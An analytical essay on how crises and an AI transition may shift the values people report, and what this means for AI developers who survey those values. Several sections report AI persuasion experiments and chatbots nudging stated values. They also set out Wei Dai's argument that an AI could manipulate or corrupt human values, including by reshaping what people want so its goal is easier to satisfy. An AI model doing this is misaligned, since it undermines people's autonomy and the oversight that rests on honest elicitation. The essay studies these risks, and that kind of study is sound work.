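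These findings may be compatible with those of Sortheix and colleagues. If a general mood of insecurity affected all young people at once, their values would shift together, and those of the unemployed would shift no more than anyone else's. Sortheix and colleagues favour this explanation because their results barely changed when they controlled for employment, income and national unemployment. They also cite Glen Elder's research on the Great Depression, which affected a whole generation of young Americans, including those who were never deprived themselves. Inglehart also later gave more weight to how insecure people feel than to economic conditions alone.

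But the results would look much the same if the crisis had little to do with the shift. The evidence that the crisis caused it would be stronger if greater hardship had led to a larger change in values, but greater hardship made almost no difference.

A 2021 study by Reeskens and Vandecasteele suggests the crisis mattered even less. They again followed people in groups, this time from 2008, when they were 25 to 64, to 2016, in 24 countries. When more of a group fell into the poorest fifth of incomes, its conservation values went down and its openness values went up, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The effects were tiny, about 0.02 points on the six-point scale for a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of poor members. They appeared mainly in the younger cohorts, as Inglehart would expect, but even the youngest people were already 25 when the crisis began.

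### Growing up in a recession

There is better evidence that a recession in youth has lasting effects on narrower beliefs than on basic values. *Growing Up in a Recession* (2014), by the economists Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo, compared Americans who came of age in different regions and years, and so under different economic conditions. Those who had lived through a recession in early adulthood were more likely to believe that success depends on luck rather than effort, wanted more government redistribution, and tended to vote for left-wing parties. The effect on their beliefs was long-lasting. Because recessions hit some regions harder than others in the same year, nationwide trends are less likely to explain these results than those of a simple before-and-after study.

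A belief about luck isn't a basic value, and someone whose first employer went bankrupt has some evidence for it. Still, AI developers may have more reason to worry about this result than about the small shifts on Schwartz's circle, because views on redistribution, like the Russians' views on abortion, are closer to what AI consultations cover.

Attitudes that people develop during a recession may also outlast it, even in those who were already adults. Reeskens and Vandecasteele expect attitudes to improve once the economy does, but they also cite research from Ireland, where the public kept blaming the government and political trust stayed low after the economy had recovered.

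Sortheix and colleagues found no significant difference between the crisis's effect on the basic values of people aged 16 to 24 and its effect on those aged 25 to 35. This does not support the idea that the youngest people are especially impressionable, though both groups might keep their new values into middle age.

### Finland becomes an information society

*Zeitgeist Effects, Fragmentation of Media Use, and Value Consensus* (Puohiniemi and Verkasalo, 2020) compared five Finnish national surveys from 1991 to 2015, with 7,172 respondents aged 15 to 75. Over those years, the share of respondents who had a computer, a mobile phone and internet access rose from 1% to 91%.

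Power fell by 0.5 standard deviations, tradition by 0.4, achievement by 0.3 and universalism by 0.2. Security rose by 0.2, and the other five values changed by 0.1 or less. Several of these shifts are larger than those after the financial crisis, but they took 24 years, and the average age of respondents rose by almost six years over that period.

Technology doesn't explain the timing of the largest changes. Puohiniemi and Verkasalo divided respondents into six groups by age and education and looked for values that moved the same way in at least five of them. Only two values met that test, both between 1991 and 1999, when power fell in all six groups and tradition fell in five. By 1999 only 34% of respondents had all three technologies. As that share rose to 91%, no value moved the same way in more than three groups.

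The timing of the changes in values fits the economy better than the new technology. In 1991 Finland was entering a deep depression as the neighbouring Soviet Union collapsed. Unemployment peaked at 19% in 1994, and the economy then grew by almost 5% a year for the rest of the decade. Puohiniemi and Verkasalo conclude that relief at the recovery affected most people's values more than the new technology did. This fits the scarcity hypothesis, since people who feel safer have less need of wealth and control. The earliest survey dates from the start of the slump, so it is not a calm baseline.

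From 2005 to 2015, the values of different age and education groups began to diverge. Young people came to value self-direction more, by 0.6 standard deviations among those with basic education and 0.3 among those with more education. People over 50 came to value security more. Puohiniemi and Verkasalo suggest that digital technology offered young people new opportunities but seemed threatening to older and less educated people. If AI has similarly uneven effects, an average of people's values might conceal a conflict between those who want more freedom and those who want more protection.

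But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The decade also included the financial crisis, Russia's intervention in Ukraine and terrorist attacks in European cities. The largest changes occurred among people aged 30 to 49 with only basic education, whose scores rose by 0.8 standard deviations for achievement and 0.6 for security. That group shrank from about one in eight respondents in 1991 to one in twenty-five (52 people) in 2015. As more Finns stayed in education, those who did not became more unusual, so the surveys may have compared different kinds of people. Puohiniemi and Verkasalo also ran 280 comparisons, of which only 9% would have passed a strict correction for chance findings. Their measure of how many different media people used explained about 1% of the variation in what they call value consensus in 2015.

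Finland's economy shrank by 8.3% in 2009 and barely grew from 2010 to 2015, yet young Finns valued self-direction more in 2015 than in 2005. Young people in the wider European sample had come to value it less, and the Finnish results make it harder to attribute that decline to the financial crisis.

### A poorer city in a harder crisis

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rich countries. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (Tobita, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 residents of Saint-Louis in 2018 with 200 others in 2022, after the pandemic and a sharp rise in food prices. Average daily consumption per person had fallen by a fifth. Most respondents were women, because the interviewers chose whoever cooked or bought the household's food. The study used a best–worst survey, as the Australian pandemic study had, and scored each value between −1 and +1.

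Power rose from −0.60 to −0.16 and achievement from −0.34 to −0.12. Self-direction fell from 0.06 to −0.22, and hedonism, universalism and both measures of benevolence also fell. Tradition, security and conformity hardly changed, and tradition ranked first in both years.

The scoring makes it less clear that hardship in Senegal made people more ambitious without making them more conservative. Like centred scores, the eleven scores must add up to zero. Power and achievement together gained 0.66 points, so the other nine values had to lose as much between them, an average of 0.07 each. Tradition lost only 0.03, and security and conformity gained slightly, so all three did better than that average. Part of the fall in benevolence may likewise reflect the rise of power rather than a loss of concern for other people.

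The item used to measure power also makes the result hard to interpret. It describes someone who thinks it is important to be rich and to have a lot of money and expensive things. A woman who can no longer afford enough rice may choose it because she now urgently needs money, even if she cares no more than before about status or control over others. The claims worker's choice of a salary was hard to interpret for the same reason.

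The pandemic studies left open whether people's values shifted because they were isolated or because they were poorer, and the Senegalese study helps with this question. In Saint-Louis, respondents shared meals with people from outside the household more often in 2022 than in 2018, and fear of infection in Senegal was fairly low. Tobita and colleagues therefore think economic pressure better explains why self-direction and hedonism fell. But their comparison of the two years is weak. The 2018 sample was tiny, the 2022 sample covered a wider range of neighbourhoods, and the share of respondents who had never been to school rose from 18.3% to 28.5%. Their reported tests compare simple averages without adjusting for these differences.

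### Which changes lasted

Sortheix and colleagues report that in European countries with low welfare spending, the values of power, achievement and conformity rose sharply just after the crisis and then fell back, so these shifts were apparently temporary. Changes in benevolence, tradition, security and universalism still seemed to be present in 2014 and may have been lasting.

The evidence isn't strong enough for that distinction. As in the pandemic studies, the data end too early. Young people's prospects were still poor in much of Europe in 2014, so they might have kept placing a high value on security only because they were still insecure. New cohorts could also keep the average high even if people who were young adults during the crisis returned to their old values.

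Researchers can avoid the second problem by following the same people. Puohiniemi and Verkasalo describe three such studies from around the time of the financial crisis, one each of Finnish students, Ingrian migrants to Finland and Italian students. In all three, universalism and security rose and achievement fell. Two years later the migrants and the Finnish students had moved back towards their earlier priorities but the Italians had not, so groups that change in the same way may recover differently.

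Testing the socialisation hypothesis takes decades, and the cause of any difference in values is hard to identify. If people who were 20 in a recession value security highly at 40, the reason could be their age, the times they are now living in or the recession. Age is always survey year minus birth year, so no survey can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Giuliano and Spilimbergo partly solved this problem by comparing people of the same age in the same year whose regions had been through different recessions. The European studies of Schwartz's values didn't make this comparison.

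### Does welfare spending reduce the shift?

If insecurity changes values, governments might prevent the change by making people more secure. Sortheix and colleagues tested whether values shifted less after the crisis in countries that spent more of their national income on social welfare. Spending made a significant difference for six of the ten values in their main model. The table gives the estimated change after the crisis, in standard deviations. "Low" and "high" spending are two standard deviations below and above the average.

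| Value | Low spending | Average spending | High spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | −0.136 | −0.084 | −0.032 |
| Power | +0.086 | −0.028 | −0.142 |
| Achievement | +0.014 | −0.056 | −0.125 |
| Universalism | −0.060 | +0.016 | +0.093 |
| Benevolence | +0.153 | +0.236 | +0.319 |
| Tradition | −0.008 | +0.061 | +0.131 |

As they had predicted, self-direction fell much less where welfare spending was high. Power rose only where spending was low. But benevolence and tradition rose more in high-spending countries, perhaps because people with some support of their own can do more for those close to them. The changes in the six values, ignoring direction, add up to 0.46 standard deviations at low spending and 0.84 at high spending. Greater welfare spending therefore went with more change overall, much of it towards caring for others and away from power.

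Tobita and colleagues liken Senegal to the low-spending European countries, and power did rise and self-direction did fall in both. They also state that benevolence and security declined in those European countries, but Sortheix and colleagues found that benevolence rose even there.

The figures also don't establish that welfare policy caused any of these differences. The estimates come from only 16 countries, which differ in many ways besides their budgets, and the patterns for power and benevolence were significant in only one of the two versions of the model. Spending is also measured as a share of national income. That share rises automatically in a recession, when income falls or more people claim benefits, so a country can look more generous because the crisis hit it harder. Reeskens and Vandecasteele used spending per head instead and found that it hardly cushioned the effects of hardship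 on young people.

Higher welfare spending did not soften the fall in stimulation and hedonism. Sortheix and colleagues suggest that people in a crisis doubt whether the support will continue. Security, the value that the claims worker moved to the top of her list, rose by about the same amount regardless of how much a country spent on welfare.

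## How an AI transition could change what people say they value

By late 2026, entry-level jobs had become scarcer in some occupations where AI can do part of the work, but economists had not found mass unemployment. Fear of AI was much more widespread than any harm they could measure. People can feel threatened by something that hasn't happened to them, as the Finnish pupils apparently did after the September 2001 attacks.

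### Jobs and fear in late 2026

Economists call an occupation exposed if AI could do many of its tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found from US payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. By 2026 the gap had reached 19%, and Vibration's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) attributes most of it to slower hiring rather than layoffs.

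The ifo Institute, an economic research centre in Munich, found a similar pattern in Germany. ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026) reports that between mid-2022 and early 2026, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that firms using AI heavily employed about as many people as would be expected based on other firms.

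Other studies find no special harm to the young. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, examined all 27 member states and found that young people's hiring rate fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2% to 8.9%. The older group's rate fell slightly more in proportion. But Eurofound looked mainly at people aged 15 to 29 and sorted occupations by how much workers use AI, whereas ifo looked at a narrower age group and at what AI could do. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Their result is compatible with the payroll figures if graduates who can't get into software or customer service find other work.

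Layoffs because of AI are rare. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports on an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers. Of the employers that used AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year. Only 9% of those gave AI as the main reason, or about 1% of all employers using AI. Yet 16% of the workers were very or extremely worried that they would lose their job to AI within a year.

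For now, the claims worker is unusual. Her 19-year-old son, who can't find a first job, is closer to the typical case. If Inglehart was right that people form their basic values mostly in youth, the effect on his values is more likely to last than the effect on hers.

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of U.S. workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a representative poll of 2,545 American adults in October 2026. In it, 57% called AI bad for society, 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

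Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) notes that fears of AI had entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey for the first time. About half of the 1,221 respondents feared that AI would harm politics, and about half that it would harm the economy. These results suggest that fear of AI is common, but they aren't evidence that it has risen, because according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, this was also the first year the survey asked specifically about AI.

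No published survey seems to have tested whether exposure to AI changes basic values. The closest is *Conditional Values*, a preprint by Flanders and Nungsari (2026). They used provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries to examine which values go with thinking that AI is good for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor. When they sorted respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, the share with a favourable view ranged only from 49% to 62%. Their study concerns how values affect opinions about AI, rather than how AI affects values. Each person was also surveyed only once, so the study couldn't have detected a change in values.

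### Lost work and lost identity

A person who loses a job in a recession can hope for a similar one when the economy recovers. If an AI system replaces a claims processor, her job may never come back, and her worry may last much longer. Still, the earlier studies of lost income and unemployment suggest only a modest effect on her basic values.

Losing an occupation for good could also deprive people of status and purpose. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure* collected the views of 386 experts in 2026, some of whom feared a "psychological crisis of irrelevance" among people without meaningful work. It isn't obvious how such a crisis would change people's values, and the experts' predictions can't settle that. If displaced workers adapt as Bardi and Goodwin describe, achievement should matter less to them. But losing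 it might instead make them value it more, as seems to have happened with the German students and freedom.

### Fear and the demand for control

In the October poll, two-thirds of Americans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Their answers could well reflect something other than a move towards security on Schwartz's circle. In the same poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Someone with that fear may want strict rules for AI because she values self-direction, while her neighbour may want the same rules because he values order. Both would give the same answer to a question about how tightly to control AI.

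Wars mostly threatened people's safety, and lockdowns restricted their freedom. AI could seem to threaten both, so fear of it might lead some people to value safety more and others to value freedom more.

How much fear a consultation finds also depends on who takes part. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Chapman survey, 46% of weekly AI users feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. The survey can't show whether using AI reduces fear or fearful people avoid AI. Either way, a company that interviews its own users, as Anthropic did, will probably find less fear than there is in the general population.

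### Persuasion by AI systems

An AI system could hold a separate conversation with every citizen, which no propagandist in earlier crises could do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive such conversations can be. They ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The median conversation in the first experiment took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

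| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the other side had lied.

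The AI also influenced what people did with real money. Participants could keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating.

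These experiments measured attitudes to policies, so they don't show that AI can change basic values. But attitudes are much of what AI developers collect when they ask people about their values. A consultation held while AI systems were campaigning for one side could record a large shift in attitudes that would mostly disappear within a year. People who talk to AI systems every day might get the repetition that Bardi and Goodwin say makes a change last, but these experiments didn't test that.

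### When an AI system asks the questions

An AI system can affect people's answers without arguing for anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the city they live in now. After each dilemma, participants completed a different third of the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think and not to recommend an action or promote any value.

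All three chatbots still shifted people's reported values. Openness to change and self-enhancement gained importance relative to conservation and self-transcendence, mainly because self-enhancement rose. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the group that only read. It had almost vanished by the third dilemma, later in the same session, which typically took half an hour.

For comparison, two weeks of lockdown raised the importance Poles gave to personal security by 0.15 standard deviations. The two studies measured different combinations of values, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable. Threat is thought to strengthen conservation values, whereas the chatbots weakened them relative to other values. If chatbots interviewed people during a crisis, the two effects could partly cancel out, and the results would look stable even though both had influenced people's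 answers.

The experiment doesn't show whether the effect is specific to AI or would follow any conversation, because no participant discussed a dilemma with another person. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their values shifted, so a developer couldn't identify the affected answers by asking people whether they liked or trusted the interviewer.

Researchers are already studying AI systems as a way to elicit values. *AI and My Values* (2026) examines how well people think language models can extract their values from casual conversation, using Schwartz's questionnaire as a benchmark. If the conversation changes people's priorities, the values the system extracts will partly reflect its own influence.

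Flattery could also distort the answers. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that the values a model expresses partly mirror the user's own. Suppose the claims worker mentions her dismissal and the interviewer agrees at length that security matters. She may end the conversation more certain of a priority she has held for only a month. The experiment doesn't show how strong this effect would be, because every conversation began with the same neutral message, partly to prevent such agreement.

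Deliberately slanted systems have stronger effects. Rahman and colleagues describe experiments in which people who wrote with a biased assistant came to share its leaning. Most didn't notice, and warnings didn't help. In a study by Teng and colleagues, five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments affected those judgments for two weeks.

### Values in unfamiliar conditions

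Some questions may be so new that people's values don't settle them. Suppose the claims worker's region asks whether an AI system trained on a dead woman's messages should be allowed to keep advising her children. The claims worker can find reasons for either answer in her concern for families, respect for tradition and belief in free choice, so her reply may depend on the question's wording.

Opinions about AI in general already show some of this uncertainty. More than one in ten respondents in Flanders and Nungsari's data had not heard of AI. Among the rest, one value, distance from religious authority, was associated with a favourable view of AI in one group and, less certainly, with an unfavourable view in another.

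The cryptographer Wei Dai, who has long written on AI safety, sees no reason to think that human values are free of weaknesses like those of machine-learning systems. These systems often fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, a problem known as distributional shift. They can also be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake, such as a photograph changed slightly so that a system misidentifies what it shows. In his view, people's values may make sense only in a limited range of situations and produce almost random answers outside it.

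Dai argues that even an AI system designed to help people could corrupt their values. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could develop, offer them pleasures far more addictive than current video games, or produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. The argument applies to elicitation most directly when a system searches for what people want most. By trying one option after another, the system could find options that exploit flaws in their judgment, much as an attacker finds images that fool a classifier.

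Deliberate manipulation would be another danger, and Dai thinks it is easier to automate than defending against it. A manipulator can check whether someone has adopted the intended value, so an AI system can learn from its successes and failures. A defender has no equally simple test for distinguishing manipulation from useful information.

Some AI safety researchers accept that people judge badly in certain conditions but think the comparison with machine learning is weak. Humans can reason explicitly and notice when they are confused, and their reasoning has worked in environments very different from the one they evolved in. Dai replies that reasoning and intuition can fail together, for instance when people talk themselves into what they already want. He also doubts that defences which usually work against human persuaders would work against much stronger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues'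 results partly support him, because participants were poor at detecting false claims. But participants' attitudes moved most of the way back, which suggests that people recover from at least one conversation of this kind.

Another objection is that a person's values can't be wrong by their own standard. Someone who faces an alien choice might just be indifferent, and an argument that later persuades her may have changed her beliefs rather than her values. Dai answers that some values are less arbitrary than others. He thinks values that people learned in familiar situations, or can justify in depth, should guide an AI system more than a guess about something they had never imagined. He admits that he has no precise account of the difference.

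Critics of Dai also argue that if people can never recognise that their values have failed in some situation, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can recognise it, their values as a whole haven't failed. But people may see that an answer was bad only years after they gave it, when designers have already built it into a system that is hard to change.

### The loop between an AI and the values it serves

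The problem is harder if an AI system changes people's values while following them. One contributor to the debate compares this to a self-driving car that steers by a weather vane mounted on its own front. The car's movement helps turn the vane.

The total change in values depends on how large each round of change is relative to the last. Suppose a crisis raises residents' average security score by 0.15 standard deviations, and the designers make the region's AI system more protective to match. Living with that system raises the score by another 0.075, the designers adjust the system again, and each further rise is half the one before. The total rise approaches 0.30 standard deviations. If each rise were nine-tenths of the one before, the total would approach 1.5, and if each were at least as large as the one before, the total would grow without limit.

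People might also react against a protective system and come to value freedom more. If each adjustment produced an opposite shift half as large as the last one, the total would settle at 0.10, below the original rise. Real values might instead keep swinging back and forth, or drift, in small steps that each seemed acceptable at the time, to a point that the people who began the process would reject.

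Nobody has measured how strong this feedback is. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the effect of one conversation had nearly disappeared by the next task, so occasional use may produce very little feedback. The result is weaker evidence about a system that people consult all day for years.

The loop also weakens a protection that AI safety researchers often discuss. An AI system with a fixed goal has a reason to keep that goal, because it would do less to achieve it after switching to another. But if its goal is to satisfy whatever people value, it can change what they value without changing its goal. It might even satisfy that goal better if people came to want things that were easy to provide.

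Less worried people reply that a very capable AI system would foresee this. Most people don't want their values corrupted, so a system that served their values would avoid corrupting them. It could try to work out what they would value without its influence. Those who are more worried doubt that this is possible in a society where AI has already affected what people learn, buy and talk about. Dai adds that some people won't care about the danger, and that an AI system that follows their wishes may not protect them from it.

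Another reply is to lock in the values people held before advanced AI arrived. Its supporters argue that new facts should change how people pursue their ultimate ends, but not the ends themselves. However, people in the 2020s have few considered views on choices that later technology might create, such as redesigning human nature through genetic engineering.

The claim that an AI system would avoid the loop is more plausible for a future superintelligent system than for those of 2026. The experiments show that today's systems can influence what people say, but no one has shown that they can work out what people would have said without the systems' influence.

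### What earlier crises lacked

An AI transition may have no clear end, unlike a war or a lockdown, after which researchers can at least hope to measure people's values. Of the experts consulted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years, and another 13% expected this in twenty or thirty. If the disruption lasts for decades, a shift in values that would fade in calmer conditions could last as long, and researchers would find it hard to distinguish from a permanent one.

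In an AI transition, unlike a pandemic or recession, the technology that disrupts people's lives could also be used to interview them about their values. One company's technology might replace a claims worker, choose the news she reads, help her write to her regional government and then interview her about what matters to her. The interview's designers might compare her letter with her answers and, if the two agreed, conclude that both were accurate, even though the same system had influenced both.

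Earlier crises also brought most people little material gain to offset their losses, whereas AI could make many people richer. If Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis is right, lasting prosperity should lead them to value security less and freedom more, which is the opposite of the effect a crisis is expected to have.

Prosperity and insecurity could also arrive together. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. In such a boom, people who owned shares or kept good jobs might come to value freedom more while those who lost work came to value security more, and the average might hardly change.

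If economic growth paid for a generous public income, the claims worker might put freedom first again without ever finding another job. But if she thought the next government might take that income away, she could be better off than before and still put security first.

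## When a changed value counts as a distorted one

People change their answers to moral questions within days, even without a crisis. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Depending on the pair of patients, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the choice the same person usually made. So the claims worker's two answers don't by themselves show that her values changed, let alone that losing her job distorted them.

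### Unsteady answers without a crisis

Each imaginary patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

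Keswani and colleagues measured steadiness in two ways. One, response stability, is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match her more frequent choice. If she sees a pair ten times and picks patient A seven times, her score is 0.7. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score about 0.62 to 0.66 over six to ten showings, because her usual choice would be whichever came up more often. So someone who departs from her usual choice 20% of the time is more than halfway from perfect consistency to chance.

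A before-and-after comparison uses only two answers from each person. If someone doesn't make her usual choice one time in five, independently each time, her answers on two occasions will differ 32% of the time even though nothing about her has changed.

Model stability measures how consistent a person's way of deciding is across sessions. For each person and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the person's choices from the patients' features. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices for 10,000 new pairs, and measured how often the predictions matched, corrected for chance. For example, if the predictions match on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. Agreement was slightly lower between sessions that were further apart.

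About a third of participants were steadier than the median on both measures, and a slightly larger share were less steady on both. Participants with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These participants may have grown tired and attended only to what mattered most, in which case an AI system should ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what they really cared about by making the choices, in which case the system should follow their later answers.

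In the second kind of change, which Keswani and colleagues call legitimate, a person's moral reasoning develops through experience and reflection. They contrast this with changes due to fatigue, wandering attention or other morally arbitrary causes. But they couldn't determine which kind of change had occurred in any individual, because the same choices fit both explanations. They conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

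The study lasted days rather than years, and views on kidney allocation aren't basic values. But the task resembles the paired comparisons that AI developers collect. AI models trained on the answers made wrong predictions more often for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both, by 5 to 16 percentage points depending on the type of model.

Answers changed most on pairs that a person found nearly equal. In the quiet year, the claims worker's ratings of freedom and security were only half a point apart, so her ranking could easily flip by accident. The same goes for residents close to the designers' threshold.

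### Standing values, passing states and noise

A simple model helps to show what a survey can and can't reveal. It is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that values really add up this way:

reported value = standing value + effect of the present state + noise

The standing value is what the person brings to any situation. The effect of the present state is whatever her current fear, hunger or cheerfulness adds to or subtracts from her answer. Noise covers misread questions, lapses of attention and other accidents that raise some answers and lower others.

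The claims worker's security rating minus her self-direction rating was −0.5 (4.5 minus 5) in the quiet year and +0.5 (5.5 minus 5) after her dismissal. Centring doesn't affect this difference. At least three explanations fit the second answer.

| Explanation | Standing value | Effect of state | Noise | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has changed her mind | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| She is frightened | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.5 |
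| She is frightened and answered carelessly | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

One survey gives the designers a single number that combines her standing values, her fear and noise, and they can't separate the three. They can reduce the noise by asking her many times or by asking many people. If the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.6, the noise in the average of nine independent answers has a standard deviation of 0.2. But averaging doesn't remove fear, which pushes all her answers in the same direction. If a whole region is frightened, a survey of 50,000 residents will give a very precise measurement of their standing values plus the effect of their fear.

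Repeated surveys can separate a lasting change in values from a temporary shift if the fear ends. Suppose the claims worker finds a job, feels safe again and takes the survey several more times. If her average returns to −0.5, her standing value never changed. If it stays at +0.5, she has changed her mind. If it settles at −0.1, then 0.4 of the one-point shift has lasted and 0.6 was temporary. The Finnish pupils' ratings of security moved back towards their old levels, which is evidence that their shift was mostly temporary.

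The method assumes that calm does not distort values, although comfort might lead people to underrate security just as fear leads them to overrate it. It also assumes that nothing else changed her values, including the surveys. The philosopher Peter Railton notes that asking people about their preferences, or even having them reflect on them, tends to alter what they express, and Rahman and colleagues' chatbots had this effect within ten minutes.

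If the upheaval never ends, the method can't separate standing values from the effects of fear. A standing value of −0.5 with a permanent fear effect of +1.0 produces the same answers every year as a standing value of +0.5 with no fear, so more surveys won't help.

Researchers could try to use changes in people's worry during the upheaval. If the claims worker's answers favour security more in her worried weeks than in her calmer ones, they could estimate what she would say with no worry. They would have to assume that worry changes her answers, rather than the reverse, and that the pattern holds at levels of calm she never reaches. The Australian pandemic researchers couldn't establish even the first assumption. And if Bardi and Goodwin are right about repetition, a fear that returns every day for ten years may become part of her standing values, leaving no separate effect to remove.

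Even if the designers could perfectly separate the lasting changes in her values from the temporary ones, they wouldn't know which part of her answer to trust. Her values can change permanently because of a lie she never discovers, or temporarily because she spent a month seeing her situation more clearly than usual and then let herself forget what she saw.

### What she would want if she knew more

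Philosophers have proposed several standards that could fill this gap, mostly while working on other problems. To compare them, suppose the claims worker's security rating rose from 4.5 to 5.5 for two reasons. When she lost her wage, she realized, correctly, that her household could last only three months without it, which accounts for 0.7 of the rise. She also read a false report that the region was about to stop paying unemployment benefit, which accounts for the other 0.3. When asked to think it over, she stands by her new ranking.

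One family of theories holds that an action is right because an ideal observer would approve of it (Kawall 2006, *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*). Roderick Firth gave the best-known defence in 1952. According to a summary published by the Swiss university EPFL, his observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine every experience vividly, has no personal stake, feels no passion, is consistent and is otherwise normal. Such an observer wouldn't share the claims worker's fear or believe the false report.

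But Firth's theory concerns what is right, and the ideal observer would give the same verdict whoever had filled in the questionnaire. That verdict could settle whether the region ought to put security first, but not whether "security first" represents the respondent's values, unless people's true values are whatever is morally correct.

Railton's standard is closer to what the designers need because it starts from the person himself. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he imagines a person, A, becoming A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position, not what A+ wants for himself. A+ wouldn't want more information for himself, for instance, because he already has it all.

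Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, even knowing how unappealing Lonnie would find them.

The claims worker's better-informed self would dismiss the false report, which would lower her security rating to 5.2, still above the 5 she gives to freedom. That better-informed self might well approve of ranking security first, because a person with three months' savings and no wage has good reason to look for safety. Two years earlier, her better-informed self might have approved of putting freedom first. Railton allows for this by defining what is good for a person at a particular time, and he sets aside the questions that arise when interests change. The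 designers want one answer for many years, so they have to address those questions.

Richard Brandt, whose *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) influenced Railton, counted a desire as rational if it would survive vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts. His test is less demanding than Railton's because, as Murphy (1999) points out, it requires the person to know only established facts rather than have full information.

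This difference matters in an AI transition. Suppose the claims worker will find a good job in eight months. Railton's advisor knows this and might want her to worry less. But nobody has established it yet, so even if she met Brandt's test and learned every available fact, she would still be uncertain about finding work and could remain cautious. On Brandt's standard, much of the insecurity people feel during a transition would be a reasonable response to what they know.

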